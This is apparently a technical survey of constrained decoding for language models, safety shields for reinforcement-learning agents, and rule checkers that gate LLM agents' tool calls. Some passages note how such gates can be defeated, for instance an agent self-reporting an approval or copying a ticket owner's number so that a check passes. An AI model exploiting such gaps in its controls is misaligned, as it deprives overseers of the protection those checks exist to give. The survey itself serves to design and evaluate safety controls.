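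Type rules exclude many more faulty programs than a grammar does, but a program that passes the type check can still be wrong. If the user wanted name.length, for example, name.length + 1 would also pass. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) analyses the benefit of such rules by comparing the programs a model tends to write, the programs in the target language and the programs the constraint allows. When the constraint matched the target language, it helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

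### How a mask shifts probabilities

A mask allows any token that some valid text can follow, however unlikely the model is to write that text. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and would go on to write valid text 1% of the time after A and 100% of the time after B. Both tokens pass the mask, so the masked system starts with A 90% of the time and must then follow it with one of the rare valid continuations.

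The alternative is to condition the model on validity, so that A's probability is the fraction of the model's valid texts that begin with A. The model writes a valid text beginning with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one beginning with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Valid texts therefore have a total probability of 0.109, and A's share is 0.009/0.109, or about 8%.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general rule. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, without any mask, completes the text x into a valid one. The correct probability of the next token v is then

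p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x).

In the example, h is 0.109 at the start, 0.01 after A and 1 after B, so the constrained probability of A is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109 = 0.083. Masking in effect replaces h(xv) with 1 whenever it is above zero. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same goal as a ratio. If the model assigns one valid text three times the probability of another, the constrained system should too.

Konathala and colleagues' layer for Warcraft maps had a related weakness, which the semantic probabilistic layer avoids with its circuit. A language model's next token depends on all the earlier ones, so calculating h exactly is intractable for long texts.

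*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how constrained decoding can reverse the meaning of a model's output. The model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither word. Of the unlikely words that remain, "real" is slightly more probable than the others, and choosing it leads to "real disaster". The correct answer allowed by the grammar was "major success".

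### Methods that correct the shift

The simplest correction is to generate without a mask and discard invalid texts. The remaining texts follow exactly the model's distribution conditioned on validity. In the example this takes about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), but for a strict grammar it can take thousands, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid text.

Other methods sample with the mask and then reweight the samples. Suppose 1,000 runs with the mask produce about 900 texts beginning with A and 100 beginning with B. Each text's weight is the product, over all steps, of the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. This weight averages 0.01 for the A texts and is 1 for the B texts. The A texts then have a total weight of 9 and the B texts 100, so drawing a text in proportion to its weight gives one beginning with A about 8% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo methods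 apply this idea during generation by dropping partial texts with low weights and copying those with high weights. ASAp (Park et al., 2024) records dead ends as it samples and steers later samples away from them. All these methods repeat the extra work for every request.

Some methods estimate h in advance instead. Ctrl-G trains a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and computes that simpler model's chance of a valid completion exactly. SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, learns only the correction. They generate 1,000 texts per grammar without a mask and record, at each token, the parser and lexer states, the token, and whether the finished text was valid. A small model learns from these records to predict validity, and SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. In the example, the prediction would be near 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which restores the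 8%.

The evaluation of SHIM used Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. The metric was divergence from the conditioned distribution, with zero being a perfect match.

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simpler version | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The averages are computed from the published figures for each grammar. ASAp did worse than plain masking here partly because Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar, since more would have taken too long. On database queries, where the grammar has many more names, SHIM did better than plain masking on three of the four test queries but worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. It is an open question whether a parser's state predicts validity equally well for a large schema with free-text fields.

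Tuccio and colleagues train the model under the mask with two rewards that don't require correct answers. One is high when the original model finds the output likely given the input. The other is high when the original model can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises generic answers. On translation into sign-language notation, document classification and recognising names, the trained models beat ordinary masked decoding by 9.8 points on average. The method doesn't aim to match the conditioned distribution and may improve on it, because conditioning restores only the model's own preferences among valid texts, which can be wrong.

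### Does masking lower accuracy?

Tam and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse when they had to write their reasoning in JSON than when they wrote freely. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because the prompts and schemas were poor. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and better prompts, and the model did at least as well with every constrained decoding engine as it did without one. The best engine improved its score by about three points on each task.

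In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic test so far, on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They attribute the losses to prompts and output formats and support this with a theorem.

Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, and let Y be the correct answer. At each step t along Y, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

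P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Each Z is at most 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. It makes the correct answer more likely if it removes any probability along the way. The theorem assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, that some allowed token always has a positive probability, that the prompt, the format and the reasoning stay the same, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

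The proof covers answers sampled at random, but most of the experiments always took the most probable token. The conclusion also holds for those experiments. If the answer without a mask was correct and valid, the mask removed none of its tokens, so the masked system gives the same answer.

The theorem is compatible with the distortion, as the example with A and B shows:

| Outcome | One attempt without a mask | Masking | Conditioning on validity |
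|---|---|---|---|
| Valid text beginning with A | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| Valid text beginning with B | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |
| Invalid text | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with a single unmasked attempt, masking makes valid texts that begin with A a hundred times as likely but doesn't change the probability of those that begin with B. If the correct answer begins with B, masking produces it 10% of the time, the same as a single unmasked attempt. Retrying until a text is valid would produce it 92% of the time. So masking can't do worse than a single unmasked attempt under the theorem's assumptions, but it can do much worse than retrying.

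The experiments separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the format. In one task, the model must give the last letter of each of four names. In the JSON setting it reasons inside a JSON field, and in the other it reasons in plain text and then answers in JSON. A format mask enforces only the structure, while the length mask also requires an answer of exactly four letters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

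| Model | JSON, no mask | JSON, format mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, format mask | Free reasoning, format and length mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

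Under the same prompt and format, the mask never lowered a score. The largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues highlight, 17.4 points for Llama3-8B, comes entirely from the length rule. The rule helped when the model's reasoning had found the right four letters but its answer dropped or repeated one. Designers can use such a rule only when they know something about the answer in advance.

The table also confirms the loss that Tam and colleagues reported. With a format mask, Llama3-8B got 1.8% of answers right when it reasoned inside JSON and 53.6% when it reasoned freely. A developer who switches from free text to masked JSON would lose those 52 points, whether or not the mask causes the loss. The difference is far smaller for the newer Qwen models, and Qwen3-8B did better with JSON. Some of the zeros in the "no mask" column occur because Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a code block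 or after an explanation as a failure.

Constraints can still lower accuracy when the theorem's assumptions fail. In a test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing", and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. If the constraint covers the reasoning as well as the answer, it may exclude reasoning that would have worked. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems. A schema with no room for reasoning is a more serious problem because the model has to answer immediately.

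Ferguson and colleagues report one loss that is harder to explain. GPT-5's share of correct fields in credit agreements fell from 87% to 70% in the structured mode. They suggest that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's capacity to attend to the document, but this seems unlikely because the engine tracks the grammar outside the network. The sample had only ten agreements with 13 fields each, so two failed documents would be enough to explain the drop. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results reflect the whole system of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator, and that researchers should measure that system as a whole.

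### Form without truth

The text has the required form if the engine implements the whole schema and the model finishes its text, but either condition can fail. When the small model Qwen3.5-2B solved school mathematics problems inside a JSON structure, 11.6% of its masked outputs still failed to parse, probably because they reached the length limit before they were complete, as some of Zhang's graphs did.

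Text that follows the grammar can still be false, and the system must fill a required field even when the source document has no value for it. Researchers have also found that format constraints can weaken the safety behaviour a model learned in training. In Nguyen and colleagues' harder version of the letter task, with eight names, all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers had the right format under the mask, but only 14% were correct. Requiring exactly eight letters raised this to 24%.

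## Shielding reinforcement-learning agents

A shield blocks or replaces a reinforcement-learning agent's unsafe actions. It needs a model of the environment as well as a safety rule, because whether a robot's next move is safe depends on how its surroundings respond. Masking tokens in text generation doesn't require such a model, since a grammar defines the valid texts in advance and the mask can check every token against it exactly.

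### A pit, a patch of ice and a rule about time

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. In the grid below, the states are the nine cells and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is.

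| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | dry | dry | dry |
| **Centre** | start | ice | goal |
| **Bottom** | dry | pit | dry |

On the ice, the robot slides down into the pit with probability 1%, whichever direction it chose, and otherwise moves as intended. Its policy picks an action in each state. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities and finds a good policy by trial and error, which includes entering the pit unless something prevents it.

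The rule "never enter the pit" applies to the whole run, so propositional logic alone can't express it. Temporal logic adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"), so the rule can be written as G(not pit). This is a safety rule, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment and later actions can't undo it. "Reach the goal within 30 steps" is also a safety rule, because a robot that hasn't arrived by step 30 has permanently violated it. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

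### Computing the shield

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It starts from a safety model, a simplified description of everything the environment might do that matters for the rule. For the grid, the model lists where each move can lead but omits rewards and probabilities. A program also translates the rule into an automaton, which keeps track of the past events needed to check the rule.

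The model and the automaton together define a game. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent picks any outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. For the grid, the calculation works backwards from the pit:

1. Remove the pit from the set of safe cells.
2. Remove every cell in which each action could lead to a removed cell. This removes the ice, since the robot may slide whichever way it tries to go.
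3. Repeat until nothing changes. Every remaining cell has at least one move that stays within the set, so the process stops with seven cells.
4. In each of these cells, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome lies in the set.

The seven cells are the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. At the start, the shield blocks the move to the right, so the robot has to take the four-step route through the top row instead of the two-step route across the ice. The rule allows the robot to stand on the ice, but once the robot is there, no action can rule out a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge.

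Their main worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the valve must stay closed for three seconds once it closes, and the tank may lose 3 litres in that time.

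Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. Because it is correct, the agent never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned so far, and always has at least one action left. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

Both results assume that the real environment does only what the model allows. The game counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because no strategy could cover events that the model excludes. If the top middle cell is also icy but the model lists it as dry, the shield will steer the robot over that cell, from which it can slide to the centre and on into the pit. This would not contradict the theorem, because the environment would have violated its assumption.

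### Learning behind a shield

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses, replacing the action only if it is unsafe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a shield for policies that output probabilities. The shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest, as a semantic probabilistic layer does with forbidden outputs. Suppose a policy at the start of the grid gives 0.6 to "right", 0.3 to "up" and 0.1 to "down", and "right" is unsafe. The shielded policy gives 0.75 to "up" and 0.25 to "down". The paper also notes that an inaccurate shield can discard actions that are both safe and optimal.

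With a post-shield, designers have to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. One is to punish the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it, though some unsafe actions may remain in the final policy. The other is to give the proposed action the reward that its replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Networks trained behind a hard output layer also need that layer after training, as in the Warcraft map example.

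Shields can also speed up learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid patrolled by an adversary, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. Their shield assumed the worst possible adversary. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary, while the unshielded ones kept getting caught throughout training. The shield's model matched the simulated grid by construction, so the experiment measures the benefit of a correct shield but not the effect of a faulty one.

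### A limit per step is not a limit overall

The shield for the icy grid would keep the agent off the ice even if the chance of sliding were one in a billion. In many environments, such a strict shield leaves the agent few actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested one on a slippery corridor beside a pit, and it allowed only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's actions. A probabilistic shield allows some risk to give the agent more freedom.

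Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. If the limit is 1% and each crossing of the ice carries a 1% risk of a fall, the robot may cross on every trip. After 100 crossings, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible, and blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. They say that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this measure of risk covers only one risky action at a time. In their test on a slippery cliff, agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still had a few accidents, though far fewer than unshielded agents.

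Heck and colleagues set a stricter requirement. The shield must keep the total probability of reaching a bad state within a limit, and it must never interfere with a policy that already meets the limit. They prove that no shield can do both, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has five states and can be pictured as a robot that a fair coin sends into a left or a right room. Each room has a pit that the robot can jump into or avoid, and the limit is 50%. A policy that jumps in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that jumps in both always ends in a pit. When the robot is about to jump in the left room, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the jump, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it allows the jump in both rooms, it lets the unacceptable policy through.

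One response is to assume how the agent would have behaved everywhere else. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have been as safe as possible, so it allows both jumps, and the total risk is 100%. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it was overly conservative in their tests.

The better response is to choose which risky choices to allow. Heck and colleagues start with the strict shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices. For each one, they compute the total risk of the worst policy the shield would allow with that choice added, and they add it only if that risk stays within the limit. In the two rooms, the shield accepts whichever jump comes first in the log and then rejects the other. With enough data, the process approaches what they call a saturated shield, which cannot allow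 any further policy without becoming unsafe. The order of the log matters because an unimportant choice accepted early can use up the risk allowance and block a more useful one.

The same method works while the agent runs, with no log to start from, as long as the shield changes only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, it could allow the left jump whenever the robot landed on the left and the right jump whenever it landed on the right. Each version would be safe, but together they would allow the policy that always jumps.

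The table gives results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell shows the percentage risk of reaching a bad state, followed in brackets by the percentage of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | Strict shield | Limit per action | Shield updated between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5 | 0 (2) | 12.5 (74) | 12.5 (94) |
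| Battery management | 47.9 | 0 (77) | 47.9 (100) | 6.2 (87) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0 | 0 (21) | 24.0 (100) | 16.0 (54) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2 | 0 (16) | 13.9 (92) | 19.7 (73) |

The shield with a limit per action broke the overall limit on two tasks, where it blocked nothing. It did well on the large drone map, but without a guarantee. With a 5% limit on that map, it let a random agent reach a risk of 10.1%. The safe shields gain much less freedom when the limit is tight. At 5%, the new shield allowed the reward-seeking agent 25% of its actions on the large map, compared with 16% under the strict shield.

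The limit also applies only to a single run from the start state, so risk still adds up across runs. An agent with a 5% risk per run could have a 99.4% chance of at least one violation in 100 runs. Limiting the risk over a robot's whole working life requires defining the run as that whole life, which makes the risk allowed for each day very small.

### Spending a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and proves that the best policy behind the shield is the best of all safe policies. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues if the agent commits in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design. The agent has a budget, which is the probability of violation it may still incur, and with each action it decides how much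 budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, an agent with a budget of 50% must choose a split before the coin toss, such as 100% on the left and nothing on the right.

On the grid, suppose the budget is 5% and the robot is on the ice, where it has a 1% chance of falling on each crossing. A fall counts as 100% risk, so the budget left after a safe crossing is at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or 4.04%. Four more safe crossings reduce this limit to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. The shield then blocks the ice, because the remaining budget is less than the 1% risk of another crossing. The total risk over the five crossings is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

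### When the probabilities are estimates

These calculations treat the 1% chance of sliding as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Suppose an engineer tests the ice 1,000 times and sees only five slides. A count that low occurs in about 7% of such tests. A shield that treats the resulting 0.5% estimate as exact allows ten crossings under a 5% risk limit, but the true risk over ten crossings is 9.6%.

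Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst values in the intervals. If the engineer sees ten slides in 1,000 tests, a 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the shield allows two crossings. With 200 slides in 20,000 tests, the upper end falls to about 1.15%, and the shield allows four. The robot therefore stays within its safety budget even if the true probabilities are the worst in the intervals, and the shield restricts it less as data accumulate.

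The main theorem shows that if every true probability lies within its interval, every policy the shield admits obeys the rule with at least the required probability in the real environment. It also shows that if each interval has probability τ of being wrong and there are ψ possible transitions, all the intervals are right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. Each interval must therefore be much more reliable than the overall result, and so wider than in the example above. Another theorem shows that the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as the intervals shrink, provided the simplified model does not merge situations that an optimal policy would need to distinguish.

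This guarantee is weaker than the strict shield's, under which the robot never falls. Here, the robot falls with at most a stated probability, unless the data were unusually misleading. The guarantee also depends on a new assumption, because no number of tests can prove that an outcome is impossible. Designers must either know in advance which outcomes can happen or assume that each possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, such as one in a thousand. If they assume a minimum, the analysis would miss a slide rarer than that.

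Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three simulated environments: media streaming, a grid with coloured bombs and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95%. Their shields met the required safety level in every environment. Shields that took the estimates as exact often fell short of it with small and moderate samples, although they frequently earned more reward. For one Pacman variant, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to check a small probability of violation, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the theorem. The method samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so designers need a faithful simulator or records of past accidents before they can build the shield.

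### Learning the shield along with the task

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once, a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that learns only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of ever having a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead.

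The limits shrink over time so that they add up to the overall limit ε. One choice for the limit at step t, counting from zero, is 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to exactly ε over an infinite run. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk then stays within ε for any task policy, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the start and the shield checks each limit correctly. These limits make the shield cautious. With an overall limit of 5%, the limit is 3.0% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth, so the robot on the grid could step onto the ice only as its first move. Dividing the 5% equally over 100 steps would allow 0.05% per step, which is too little for the robot to ever step onto the ice. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

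How the shield checks the limit determines what the theorem is worth:

- **With known probabilities,** the shield computes the risk exactly, and the overall limit holds from the first step of training.
- **With a learned model,** the shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's own experience. The limit holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which any danger must show itself and ε′ is slightly below the limit per step. For a nine-cell grid with H = 10 and ε′ = 0.05%, this gives over 20 billion visits to each combination of state and action, before an unspecified constant. The bound is a worst case, but it offers no protection in early training.
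- **Without a model,** the agent learns the risk of each action directly from the violations it experiences. The theorem states that the estimates converge and that the resulting policy meets the overall limit. It does not bound the number of violations on the way there.

Shields were attractive because they kept the agent safe while it learned. The version without a model loses this advantage, because the agent has to fall into the pit, or come close, to learn about it from experience.

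In small simulated environments, Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method reached the required safety level in almost all cases and fell short mainly in the larger environments. They also compared the version with known probabilities against ProbShield, which divides the risk among the possible next states. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule and the average return (total reward per run).

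| Task | Required | RecReg: safe runs | RecReg: return | ProbShield: safe runs | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96 | 95.1 | −21.4 | 99.0 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95 | 100 | 1.00 | 97.8 | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99 | 99.7 | 26.3 | 98.5 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99 | 99.7 | 1.00 | 99.3 | 0.97 |

The two results below the required level are within measurement error. In theory, ProbShield gives up no reward beyond what safety requires. Its lower returns here probably come from the choices about dividing the budget, which multiply the options the agent must learn to use and can make a more permissive shield harder to learn with.

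For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the tables of states with DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its environment and uses it to predict the consequences of actions. They tested this on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, with a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded agent earned more reward than the competing methods and had a low violation rate. The theorems carry over only if the learned model is accurate enough, which nobody can verify for a network that predicts a video game. The shield is therefore a learned component that usually works but does not guarantee that the agent follows the rule.

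### Why few people use shields

Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has a well-developed theory but few applications, and they name two obstacles. The first is software. They know of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, Tempest, which ran from the command line. Most reinforcement-learning research uses Python, so users had to write their own code to connect the two. Pranger and Könighofer's new library, TempestPy, largely removes this obstacle by letting users compute a shield and attach it to a standard training program in a few lines of Python.

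The second obstacle is building the safety model. Someone has to describe the environment in a specialised language and leave out the details that don't matter for the rule, without invalidating the result. Few reinforcement-learning researchers have the training to do this. Pranger and Könighofer's new software generates the model automatically for simple grid worlds, but they call the task a formidable challenge for any other environment. The software also stores every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small environments.

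The reported tests offer little evidence from physical machines. Heck, Hamel-De le Court, Goodall, Pranger and their co-authors all worked in simulation, mostly with grids and games. Heck and colleagues came closest to an operational problem with a task in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out.

Work on robots is closer to practical needs but has also been tested only in simulation. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers rules with deadlines, such as requiring a drone to return regularly to a charging station on a moving vehicle. The drone knows the vehicle's top speed but not where it will go. Suppose the drone flies at up to 5 metres per second, wind can slow it by 1, and the vehicle is 120 metres away and moves at up to 1 metre per second. If 60 seconds remain,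 the vehicle could be 180 metres away by the deadline. The drone can cover that distance in 45 seconds at its worst-case speed of 4 metres per second, so it has 15 seconds to spare and can keep exploring. As the margin approaches zero, the system overrides the learned policy and steers the drone towards the charger.

The calculation assumes that the drone can move in any direction at full speed at any moment. A real aircraft has to turn and accelerate, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of such motion out of their paper.

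## Formal rules on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which ordinary software carries out. A customer-service agent might look up an order and issue a refund, and a coding agent might write a program and run it. Computing a shield in advance would require a safety model of customers, databases, websites and the effects of arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to write one. Designers therefore still place a shield between the agent and its environment, but they do not compute it from a safety model. Instead, a program checks each proposed call against a list of rules and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

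Without a model, this program cannot look ahead. On the icy grid, a checker with the rule "never enter the pit" would let the robot step onto the ice, even if it could then slide into the pit. This is usually less of a problem in office work, where an agent can nearly always do nothing, which breaks no prohibition. But a checker that only blocks calls can't enforce duties, such as telling a customer about a cancelled flight within a day.

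### From a sentence to a decision

Suppose a company's rule is "no refund above 100 euros without approval". One language for such rules is Cedar, which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed for access control. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a Cedar policy as a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules. Each rule covers certain principals (who is acting), actions and resources, and may add conditions on the context, such as the amount of a refund. In simplified form, the refund rule is:

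`permit (principal, action == process_refund, resource) when { context.amount <= 100 || context.approved };`

The sign `||` means "or". Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, as *RAISE* (2026) notes, so this one line also forbids everything else. A decision then takes four steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund of 150 euros for an order.
2. The software that runs the tools intercepts the call and looks up whether an approval is on record. In AgentCore, a service for running agents, AWS does this at a gateway outside the agent's own code.
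3. Cedar evaluates the condition. The amount is above 100 and there is no approval, so the rule doesn't apply and Cedar denies the call.
4. The software reports the refusal to the agent. Cedar itself returns only "allow" or "deny", but *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a prototype that adds a third outcome, which passes the request to a person.

| Proposed refund | Approval on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
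| 100 euros | no | allow |
| 150 euros | no | deny |
| 150 euros | yes | allow |
| 60 euros, three times for the same order | no | allow each time |

Each decision follows the formula exactly, but the formula may not match the natural-language requirement. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the example requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule uses `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. If the refund tool counted in cents, the approval rule above would apply to any refund over one euro.

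The formula also depends on the facts it receives. If the agent itself reports whether a refund has approval, a false report can satisfy the rule. The approval must also name the order and the amount, or it could be used for a different refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls with formally proved procedures, therefore limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

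Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement, which is the response if the check holds. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider is only a soft constraint, because the model may still go ahead. For the refund rule, asking the user would be a mistake, because the user of a customer-service agent is the customer who wants the money.

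### Tests of hand-written rules

Wang and colleagues wrote rules from descriptions of specific risks and then tested the rules on those risks. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a test of a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, and a person judged 58 of those 333 harmless. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stop over 90% of unsafe code, which matches these counts only if one excludes two categories whose 58 programs did not contain the intended flaw. The checks took about 3 milliseconds in runs that averaged 25 seconds. Because the rules were written for the risks tested, the results are little evidence of how well they would handle risks that nobody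 had listed.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), university researchers with no such product to sell, carried out a broader evaluation in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They examined the written policies for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). The share was 94% for the car assistant but 60% for the medical-records assistant, whose policy a language model had written for the study. Of the 93 requirements, 88 needed only simple methods such as checking a tool call's arguments or asking for confirmation.

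They then ran the agents with and without these checks. The agents' instructions included the full policy in both conditions. Figures are percentages of tasks.

| Test | Model | Broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |

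With the checks, violations were zero by construction, since the program that blocked calls also defined what counted as a violation. The completion rates are more informative. The checks did not lower any of them, although only the gains in the last two rows were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

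One of their checks depends on an input that the agent supplies. The original tool for cancelling a ticket takes only the ticket number. The checked version also takes a user number and requires it to match the ticket's owner. If the agent copies the owner's number from the ticket, the check passes for any customer, unless another rule ties the number to the person who logged in.

### When a language model writes the rules

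Writing rules by hand is slow, so many systems have a language model translate a company's policy into rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. For a household robot, one rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. The rules' recall suggests that they stopped 71% of the hazardous tasks, although a table in the same paper gives 95.6% for what seems to be the same quantity. In driving, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one rule about speed in fog and rain applied only to the fast lane.

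Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such translations are defective. They work for a company, Corners, and tested their own system, which translates a policy into rules with a language model, checks the rules with ordinary code and enforces those that pass on every tool call. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

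The system's checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because the rules could not work as written. In the end, the system kept only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 shop candidates. A more capable translating model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidates relied on an argument that the tool doesn't accept.

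These checks find rules that cannot work, but a rule that passes them may still be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore also replay the rules over recordings of the agent running without a gate. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 96% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent did its job correctly.

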